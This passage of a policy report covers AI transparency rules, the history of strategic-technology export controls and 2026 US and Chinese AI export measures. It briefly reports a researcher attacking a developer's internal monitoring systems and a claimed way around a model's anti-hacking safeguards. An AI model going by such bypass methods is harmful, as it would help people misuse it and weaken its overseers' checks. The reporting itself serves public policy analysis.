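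Chinese officials learn about the industry in other ways, such as through advance registration of some AI technology exports. A developer that sells abroad may also have to answer foreign regulators' demands for data.

#### The American review

Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models*. The tests of the model's hacking ability are classified. If the model exceeds a threshold, the NSA can designate it a "covered frontier model". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that this designation is also classified, so the public may never learn that a model it uses has received it.

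Some secrecy is sensible, because detailed results could show criminals which model to use and for what. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats all developers alike. If the government bought shares in OpenAI, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI's models faced the same threshold as Anthropic's. Officials could publish the list of designated models, or let a congressional committee see the results, without releasing the tests.

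*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft of the order in May after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Both the draft and the signed order ruled out compulsory licensing.

Even a voluntary review can put a developer at risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's strongest models ten days after the order, citing a possible way around their safeguards. Developers may conclude that reporting a weakness could cost them sales, but also that officials will be harsher if they find it themselves. Developers will be more honest in the review if they expect the government to give them a deadline to repair any fault they report before it considers a ban.

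#### California's law

SB 53 gives the public more information than the federal review does. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and issue a public report with each new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also tell the authorities within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

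The law covers all of the largest developers, including those that the federal government is trying to promote. California also has a reason to be lenient, since it taxes many of their employees. But it doesn't own shares in these companies or run export policy, and its officials have less to lose than federal officials do from embarrassing one of them.

### Models used only inside companies

Developers often use a model internally long before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic also used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 extensively before its release. These models can write the company's code, carry out safety tests and help train their successors, so an unnoticed fault could affect later models.

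The law gives outsiders little information about how developers use their models internally. Under SB 53, large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. The EU's code calls for a description of how a developer uses its model. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers these models. China's filing system does not, because it covers only services offered to the public.

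Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and oversight. The reports would cover, for example, how long a model works without human direction and what share of its changes to the training process a person reviews. Developers could give exact figures to regulators and auditors, and summaries to the public.

They recognise the danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. If one developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might rush to do the same. Confidential reports would reduce that risk, provided the agency receiving them was not trying to win the race. A government that backs the industry might read the same figures as a reason to push its developers harder.

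Independent experts can sometimes test a company's systems without making anything public. A researcher from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But Anthropic chose to allow this, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

### Why do Chinese developers publish weights but few risk tests?

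Chinese developers are unusually open about how their models work. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored 75 per cent for model information in the transparency index, while Google and OpenAI scored zero. Yet the Chinese companies said little about risks, and the Future of Life Institute gave all three that it graded a failing mark for risk assessment. The state may want them to stay quiet, or they may have commercial reasons.

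Some evidence points to state direction. Officials discourage some scientists from publishing abroad, and under the 2021 rule on software flaws, the state should see certain security information first. A test of a model's hacking ability might reveal such information. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the companies for leaving safety to the government.

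China is unlikely to impose a general ban on discussing catastrophic AI risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of several leading models, including Chinese ones, that covered cyberattacks and biological threats. Zhang and colleagues report that in the same month a group of Chinese companies updated their joint safety commitments and promised to assess misuse in "frontier fields" more thoroughly. When DeepSeek submitted its R1 model to the journal *Nature* in 2025, the reviewers asked for more information about safety, and DeepSeek added it, apparently without objection from Beijing.

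The need to catch up with competitors explains the openness better. A company that is behind has fewer secrets to lose, and publishing its weights and methods brings it users, recruits and free improvements from outside developers. Risk tests bring few of these benefits. They require money and computing power, and a bad result could frighten customers or give the US government a reason to act against the company. Meta, an American company with open weights and no state shareholder, made similar choices and got the same two scores as DeepSeek.

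IBM and AI21 Labs show that open-weight developers can also report risks. Their business customers may have asked for this reporting, and their models were less powerful than the leading ones, so they probably had fewer alarming results to disclose. DeepSeek and Alibaba compete for a much wider public, many of whom choose a model for its price and ability.

The state still affects disclosure through what its rules leave out. A Chinese developer can meet its legal duties with content tests whose results only the regulator sees. The state seems more likely to have neglected public disclosure than to have directed developers to avoid it.

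Companies may not keep publishing the weights of their best models. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its most capable model at the time, without publishing the weights, although it continued to publish those of smaller models. No government order appears to have prompted the decision. Alibaba sells hosted access to its models through its own cloud business, and customers who can download the best model have less reason to pay for that access.

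## How have states decided which strategic technologies to export?

Alibaba itself decided not to publish the weights of Qwen3-Max. With older strategic technologies, the government usually made the final decision, and it seldom considered only the danger. States have tended to release a technology when buyers could get it elsewhere, when an important industry needed the sales, or when they could offer a limited version. Withholding a technology has worked best when the main suppliers agreed to do it together.

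### Nuclear plants and the sale to Brazil

Eliza Gheorghe, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2019 that competition between suppliers largely explains how nuclear weapons spread. Sellers that fear losing a contract offer lower prices, better equipment and looser rules on its use. The most dangerous items they sell are enrichment plants, which can turn uranium into bomb material, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

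Suppose a country would earn $1 billion by selling a technology, but would suffer $3 billion in security harm if the buyer got it from any supplier. If there is one rival supplier, with a 50% chance of selling if the country refuses, refusing avoids $1.5 billion of expected harm, so the country should refuse. With two such rivals acting independently, the chance that neither sells is only 25%. Refusing then avoids $750 million of expected harm, less than the $1 billion the sale would earn, so the country sells. If all three suppliers face the same harm and agree to refuse, each avoids the full $3 billion.

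India exploited competition between nuclear suppliers in the 1950s. Its nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, visited Moscow in 1955 while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor, and Indian officials told Western suppliers just enough about rival offers to worry them. India got good equipment and refused international inspections, accepting only looser arrangements with individual suppliers. A Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology helped India make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

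India's 1974 nuclear test led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate, and in 1975 they began organising the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines of January 1976, members were not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none. The United States also got France to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant to South Korea, while Canada threatened to withhold reactors. By Gheorghe's count, seven of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons had done so by 1974, two more did by 1990, and only one has since.

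These numbers fit the argument, but ten cases cannot separate the group's effect from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) gives more weight to strategy than to commerce, and finds that states tend to give sensitive nuclear help where it would constrain their enemies more than themselves. The group also had gaps. In 1978 Romania bought French equipment for extracting plutonium, at a better price and with lighter inspections than an American company had offered.

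In June 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight nuclear power plants along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. At about 12 billion marks, it was the largest single export in German history. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, finds that the motives were mostly domestic. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt faced an economic crisis and discontented unions, and the government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. The reactor maker KWU, a joint venture of Siemens and AEG, wanted a share of a market that American firms dominated. The economics and research ministries supported the sale, while the Foreign Office wanted tighter limits on what Brazil would get. The state also took on financial risk. Gall (1976) reports that five banks lent $1 billion for the first two plants at favourable rates, with a public development bank financing half.

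The United States asked West Germany to wait on its nuclear deal with Brazil until supplier countries could agree on a common policy. German officials replied that they were pessimistic about reaching one, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. They also warned that Brazil would not buy the reactors without enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, feared that France would take the order if West Germany gave it up.

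Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands, which had developed them with West Germany, vetoed the export. West Germany instead offered an unproven enrichment process called the jet nozzle. Its chief negotiator thought the process would be hard to misuse because it used so much electricity. Bandarra notes that South Africa later used nozzle technology in making nuclear explosives.

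The sale damaged relations with Washington, especially after Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, attributes the mixed results of American pressure in such cases partly to Washington's competing interests. Bonn kept to the Brazilian contract but announced in 1977 that it would license no more reprocessing plants. The Dutch held up uranium deliveries until 1978, when the governments agreed on special arrangements for storing plutonium. Priorities changed in Brazil and West Germany in the 1980s, and only one of the eight power plants ever operated.

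Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* counts Brazil among the countries that faced suppliers' discipline. The evidence only partly supports this. The suppliers' group did not stop the agreement, and the British and Dutch veto did more to limit what Brazil received.

The sale fits the class-based account, according to which governments push exports hardest when demand at home is weak. Protests against a planned power plant at Wyhl had made the German industry's home market less certain. But Schmidt also needed the support of workers who wanted jobs. The suppliers' group is easier to explain in mercantilist terms, because two rival powers cooperated to preserve an advantage over everyone else.

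### Encryption and its weak export versions

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible values. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the government generally applied lighter export controls to products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Netscape therefore offered a version of its browser with strong encryption in the US and a weaker version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break a message from the weaker version in eight days.

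The National Security Agency and the FBI pressed for limits so they could keep reading foreign and criminal communications. They also supported schemes in which a third party would hold a copy of every key. By 1997 the evidence on privacy, security and cost weighed heavily against these schemes, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*.

Software companies argued that the controls cost them sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. An industry-funded study in 1999 counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that companies and privacy groups lobbied Congress, where five committees amended a bill to loosen the controls. The Clinton administration opposed the bill but gradually gave way.

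In 1998 US officials relaxed the rules for 56-bit encryption products and for stronger ones sold to customers such as insurance companies. In September 1999 they announced that firms could export keys of any length to most users after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new rules took effect in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that the industry saw them as a victory. The official in charge soon said that the United States would relax its controls again if the European Union did, according to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. Governments can thus follow one another in loosening controls as well as in tightening them.

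Many websites and browsers kept accepting the weak keys after the rules that created them had ended, so that old software would still work. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between two computers push modern software into using export-grade encryption, then break it and read the traffic. The flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners, so the export rules had weakened the US security they were meant to protect.

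The original encryption controls fit the mercantilist account, because they protected an intelligence advantage over other countries. Their removal fits the market account, which emphasizes bargaining between firms and officials. Privacy groups also wanted strong encryption, and online trade depended on it, so it would be misleading to call the removal regulatory capture.

### Satellites and the disputed price of control

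In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's lighter ones. The same year, a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral took part in the investigation, and its competitor Hughes had helped investigate an earlier failure. Members of Congress feared that the companies' advice would improve Chinese missiles, so Congress returned satellites to the munitions rules, effective March 1999. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing $32 million, to settle the cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

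The industry said the change was ruinous, but estimates of the damage start from different figures for the American market share. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), a trade group said the share had fallen from 75 to 45 per cent in under two years. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) cites a think tank's figures of 83 per cent before 1999 and 50 per cent afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) gives 63 per cent for 1996 to 1998 and 41 per cent for 2002 to 2005.

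Estimates of lost sales vary even more. An aerospace trade association claimed losses of $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*. The Commerce Department's export control bureau surveyed the space industry and estimated losses of $988 million to $2 billion over the four years from 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. The bureau added up the companies' own estimates. Many of the companies wanted the rules changed, which gave them a reason to estimate high, but they could not count customers who had never approached them.

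Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the controls did much less harm than the industry claimed. The revenue figures count a satellite in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order, so the early fall mostly reflects orders placed before 1999. A telecommunications slump also reduced demand, as The Space Review acknowledges. The French company Alcatel began advertising satellites free of controlled American parts in 2002 but did not launch one until 2005. By 2013 the American share of revenue had risen to 69 per cent, while the munitions rules were still in force.

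The recovery suggests that the largest satellite makers could cope with the rules. Parts suppliers may have suffered more. In the Bureau's survey, 336 organisations said they had avoided exports under the munitions rules, and 257 said the controls had encouraged foreigners to avoid American products or design their own products without them.

A January 2013 law allowed the president to return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department, and many commercial satellites moved in November 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) kept strict limits on exports to China. Even a foreign satellite with a single controlled American part needed a licence to go there. Hoffner thinks the reform was politically possible because it excluded China and because defence cuts had made commercial customers more important. Exporters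 got freer trade with allies but could not regain the Chinese market. This outcome supports the mercantilist account, and the original 1998 decision counts against the idea that leading exporters simply control their regulators.

### Spyware licences and facial recognition

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that can secretly take over a mobile phone and copy its messages. NSO sells to governments and needs export licences from Israel's defence ministry. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that Israeli leaders had used these licences to win diplomatic support. Mexico and Panama shifted towards Israel in United Nations votes after getting Pegasus, and sales to Gulf states helped Israel reach its 2020 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

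The UN votes do not prove a bargain, because a country that is growing friendlier to Israel is also more likely to get a licence. The newspaper's account of Saudi Arabia is stronger evidence. When the Saudi licence expired in 2020, the ministry refused to renew it, citing abuses. It reversed its decision after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

The first people harmed were the journalists, activists and opposition politicians whose phones NSO's customers broke into. Israel tightened its rules once the scandal threatened its own interests. In November 2021, after news organisations had published evidence of widespread abuse, the US government restricted American exports to NSO. Israel then cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. The shorter list left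 out Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Mexico. Israel behaved as one would expect of a mercantilist government, trading a dangerous product for influence and responding to the harm to foreign victims after an ally retaliated.

China's sales of facial recognition are harder to attribute to a deliberate state policy. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. It found that China was unusually likely to export this technology, even compared with its exports of other advanced goods. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. These countries showed no such preference for American facial recognition or for other advanced Chinese products.

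Beijing may promote these sales to help friendly rulers stay in power. But rulers facing protests have their own reasons to buy, and Chinese companies had already developed suitable products at home. In an earlier study, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and that the companies with these contracts became more likely to export. State orders therefore helped create the exporters, even if officials did not choose the foreign buyers. Both the mercantilist and the market accounts can explain this pattern. Political institutions in the importing countries also weakened around the time of the purchases, but this does not show that the technology caused the weakening.

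In October 2019 the US government restricted American exports to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, over repression in Xinjiang. The restrictions did not limit where these companies could sell their own products.

### What predicts release?

| Technology | Could buyers go elsewhere? | Did suppliers coordinate? | Limited version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
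| Nuclear technology for Brazil | Yes, probably to France | Only on centrifuges | Jet nozzle | Sold |
| Encryption | Yes | Partly | 40-bit keys | Weak version sold, then strong |
| American satellites | Yes, to Europe | No | None | Restricted, then freed except to China |
| Israeli spyware | To a few other firms | No | No access to American phone numbers | Sold to chosen governments |
| Chinese facial recognition | Yes | No | None | Sold widely |

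When foreign companies already offer a technology, governments face strong pressure to allow its export, because the security case for refusing is weaker and more sales are lost. Governments can resist that pressure, as Congress did when it kept satellites under munitions rules for 15 years while European companies offered alternatives. Controls can also create the foreign competition that is later used to argue against them. In the Bureau's survey, 128 organisations said export controls had helped to create foreign competitors, although companies that dislike a rule have reason to blame it for their rivals' success.

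Low dependence on exports helps explain the satellite case. According to Hoffner, an official study put the sales lost between 2003 and 2006 at about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue and 17 per cent of its foreign sales. Foreign sales therefore made up only about 6 per cent of revenue, so Congress could restrict them without threatening most of the industry. The West German reactor industry was in a much weaker position because it needed more orders to stay competitive and few countries were still open to new suppliers.

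A supplier cartel works best when there are few suppliers and they fear the same outcome. The three countries that shared the centrifuge could easily keep it from Brazil, but no government could have organised the makers of 805 encryption products into a cartel. Gheorghe expects nuclear coordination to weaken as rivalry grows between the United States, China and Russia. But competition does not loosen every export condition, because buyers may want some of them. Finland, for example, used its bargaining position to get a safer reactor from the Soviet Union.

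Governments can more easily approve the export of a limited version of a technology, because officials on both sides of the debate can claim to have won. NSO, for example, set up Pegasus so that foreign customers could not use it against American phone numbers. This limit addressed one government's main objection but did not protect people elsewhere. The jet nozzle and the 40-bit key show that officials may also misjudge how long a technical limit will last or whom it will harm.

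These are all well-known disputes, and many refusals never became public. The four conditions may therefore be better at predicting which exports cause a political fight than which ones a government will allow.

### Physical goods and copied software

Governments keep some power over physical exports after the sale. A reactor takes years to build and needs fuel, so the Dutch could still bargain over Brazil's programme three years after the agreement. But people can copy designs. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan later supplied enrichment technology to Iran and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years of work and imported parts, which gave other governments chances to interfere.

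Software spreads faster than physical goods. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free, and copies soon appeared abroad. Supporters later exported its code legally as a printed book and scanned it back into computers. American export controls still had an effect, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. Ordinary customers abroad therefore went without strong encryption, even though a determined criminal or foreign government could get it.

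Pegasus is also software, but a copy soon stops being useful because Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws it exploits. Customers need regular updates from NSO, so Israel can put pressure on a government long after the first sale. An open-weight AI model is more like PGP, while hosted access gives the provider even more control than NSO has. AI chips are physical goods, like reactors and satellites, so a government can stop them at the border.

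## How are the United States and China deciding which AI capabilities to export?

In June 2026 the United States stopped foreigners from using two American models over the internet, although it was letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. In October, China proposed almost the reverse. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet, but Chinese firms would need a licence to export the technology behind the largest models. The Chinese draft seems aimed more at protecting an advantage than at preventing misuse. American policy is harder to reduce to one aim, because officials made the main decisions case by case in talks with companies.

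### Selling complete American systems

The Biden administration's last major AI export rule, from January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most countries faced caps, and China and other rivals could get almost none. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

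President Trump put more weight on sales. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI systems for export. Each proposal must cover chips and data-centre equipment, data preparation, models, security measures and applications in fields such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. Officials can support the proposals they choose with loans, guarantees, equity or insurance against political risk.

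The order's stated aims include making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. This reasoning is mercantilist because a rival's lost customer counts as a gain. The systems must still comply with export controls, so the Commerce Department has something close to a dual mandate, both recruiting AI exporters and deciding what they may export.

### Chip sales to China for a share of the revenue

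In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to meet earlier limits on sales to China. It relented in July after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed to Trump. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China, though Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

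The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on export licences, forbids application fees.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, this time in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure used in American export rules. Officials also found a safer way to collect the money, through a tariff. Under rules from January 2026, chips made in Taiwan enter the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff and the chips are independently tested before they continue to China. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it sells to American customers. It still could not sell its newest chips to China.

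The payment looks more like the price of a permit than a charge for the harm that each sale does to American security, because officials published no estimate of that harm and the rate fell from 20 to 15 per cent in negotiation. Even if the payment could be defended as such a charge, it would not prevent the harm. If $1 billion of chips helped China's armed forces enough to cost the United States $400 million, the $250 million tariff would not cover the loss. The tariff also gives the government a financial reason to want more sales, even if its security officials advise against them.

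Lutnick offered another justification in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing had good reason to resist that dependence. The same month, the Cyberspace Administration questioned Nvidia about hidden ways to control the H20. Nvidia said there were none, but officials then discouraged firms from buying the chip.

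They treated the H200 similarly. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly turned the chips away, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month the government reportedly approved several hundred thousand for a few large companies. It seems to have wanted its leading developers to have enough computing power without taking too many orders from Huawei. As List recommended, Chinese developers give up better chips now so that the country can make its own later.

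### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump created the voluntary review of frontier models, the Commerce Department moved from controlling chips to controlling the use of models. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both could find software flaws, and Fable, which was available to the public, had safeguards against being used for hacking. A letter from Lutnick required a licence before any foreigner could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees.

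A provider may know where a customer pays bills or connects to the internet, but neither reveals citizenship. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide that evening.

An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said another company claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

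Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the method had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also argued more generally that no developer can yet block every such method, so applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

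The two sides settled the dispute in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations, including companies that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos again, but Fable stayed switched off. The permission also covered the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had brought "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026).

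The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the models could do, and it gave officials the partners' names. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks. Lutnick wrote on X that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests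 (Bove, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how much safer the models had become since 12 June.

#### Is using a model over the internet an export?

American export rules have long treated some transfers inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, that counts as exporting it to China. The order against Anthropic went much further, because Anthropic's customers sent requests to its computers and got answers back without ever receiving the models.

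*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, from the export regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

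The government needed to show that these powers cover a model. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another product, and Lutnick did not identify one in his letter. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights or code, which are easier to compare with ordinary software.

It also had to treat remote use as a transfer. But in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau had told companies that a customer could run software on a provider's computers without a licence, as long as no code or technology changed hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

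The military intelligence rule was a poor basis for a worldwide order because the rule names particular countries. The order also stopped people in Canada from using Fable to write legal software. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that officials had reason to fear foreign spies would use the models for hacking.

Legion, a California firm that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June, saying that the order had immediately cut off its Canadian developers from their main tool. It asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual law on reviewing agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that officials had exceeded their powers.

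The court never ruled on Legion's lawsuit over the US export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. That question is still open, and any company that sells AI services online has to allow for the possibility of a similar letter.

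#### What was the order for?

The official explanation fits how the restrictions ended. If a model can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, it makes sense to give it to the defenders of power grids and banks a few weeks before everyone else. The exemptions of 26 June gave such defenders early access to Mythos, and OpenAI's limited release followed the same pattern.

Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. As written, the export order left American criminals free to use the models and cut off hospitals and banks in allied countries that could have used them for defence. Officials probably chose export law because it was the strongest tool they had. Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing, so the government could not forbid a release at home. By restricting foreigners' access, it got a worldwide recall that no American safety law provided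 for.

Some evidence suggests that a quarrel with Anthropic was behind the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. Anthropic also received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. But OpenAI had shown officials its models and accepted a limited release, while Anthropic had gone ahead against the administration's wishes. The order was also short-lived, which makes a plan to ruin the company less likely.

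The details that have emerged make it look less likely that a competitor swayed the government for its own commercial benefit. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Amazon develops its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it had a lot to lose from the shutdown.

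At a congressional hearing in July, the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, refused to confirm that report and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the risk assessment to another part of the Commerce Department, naming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer, however, had found little sign that the centre's tests affected the decision. Kessler also told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process. That warning gives developers good reason to treat the review as compulsory.

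### China's draft catalogue

China has a catalogue of technologies that firms may not export, or may export only with a licence, and has revised it regularly since 2001. In recent years it has mostly added methods for processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, industries in which foreigners depend on China, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology. The government has also used the catalogue in disputes. In 2020 it added algorithms after President Trump told TikTok to sell its American business to a US company or face a ban, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

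On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's technology export catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of them and require licences for the other 26. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI technologies.

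The bans cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it could attack defence, core government or critical infrastructure systems. Firms also could not export high-performance agents meant for use in such systems, or models they had trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licence requirements are broader. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists chip design, software for finding security flaws, methods of running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of the largest models.

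That core technology includes weights, source code, designs and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model would come under the rule if it met any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest had used about a fifth of the calculations needed to reach it. But four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

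The two thresholds give such different results because Chinese developers save scarce computing power with a design called a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter in use for each piece of text. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion pieces of text would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about an eighth of the computing threshold. If it used all its parameters every time, it would need 4.8 × 10²⁶, almost five times the threshold. The parameter test therefore suits the way Chinese firms build models, though a developer could avoid it by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters.

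The top-ten test is much vaguer. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a special ability, worldwide request volume, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), DeepSeek's V4-Pro reaches the top ten with only 1.6 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek has already published the model's weights, so the new rule would not restrict them.

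#### One model, several legal results

The commerce ministry said that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) carries its full answers to reporters. For a model above one of the thresholds, they lead to these results:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, a website or another company's software | No licence |
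| A reduced version that runs on a phone or personal computer | No licence |
| Weights already available to the public | No licence |
| A new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer receives private weights | Ordinary licence |

An automatic licence should let an export go ahead as soon as the firm reports it. The ministry has not published all the details. Akin notes that the easier procedures apply only to restricted technologies, not banned ones.

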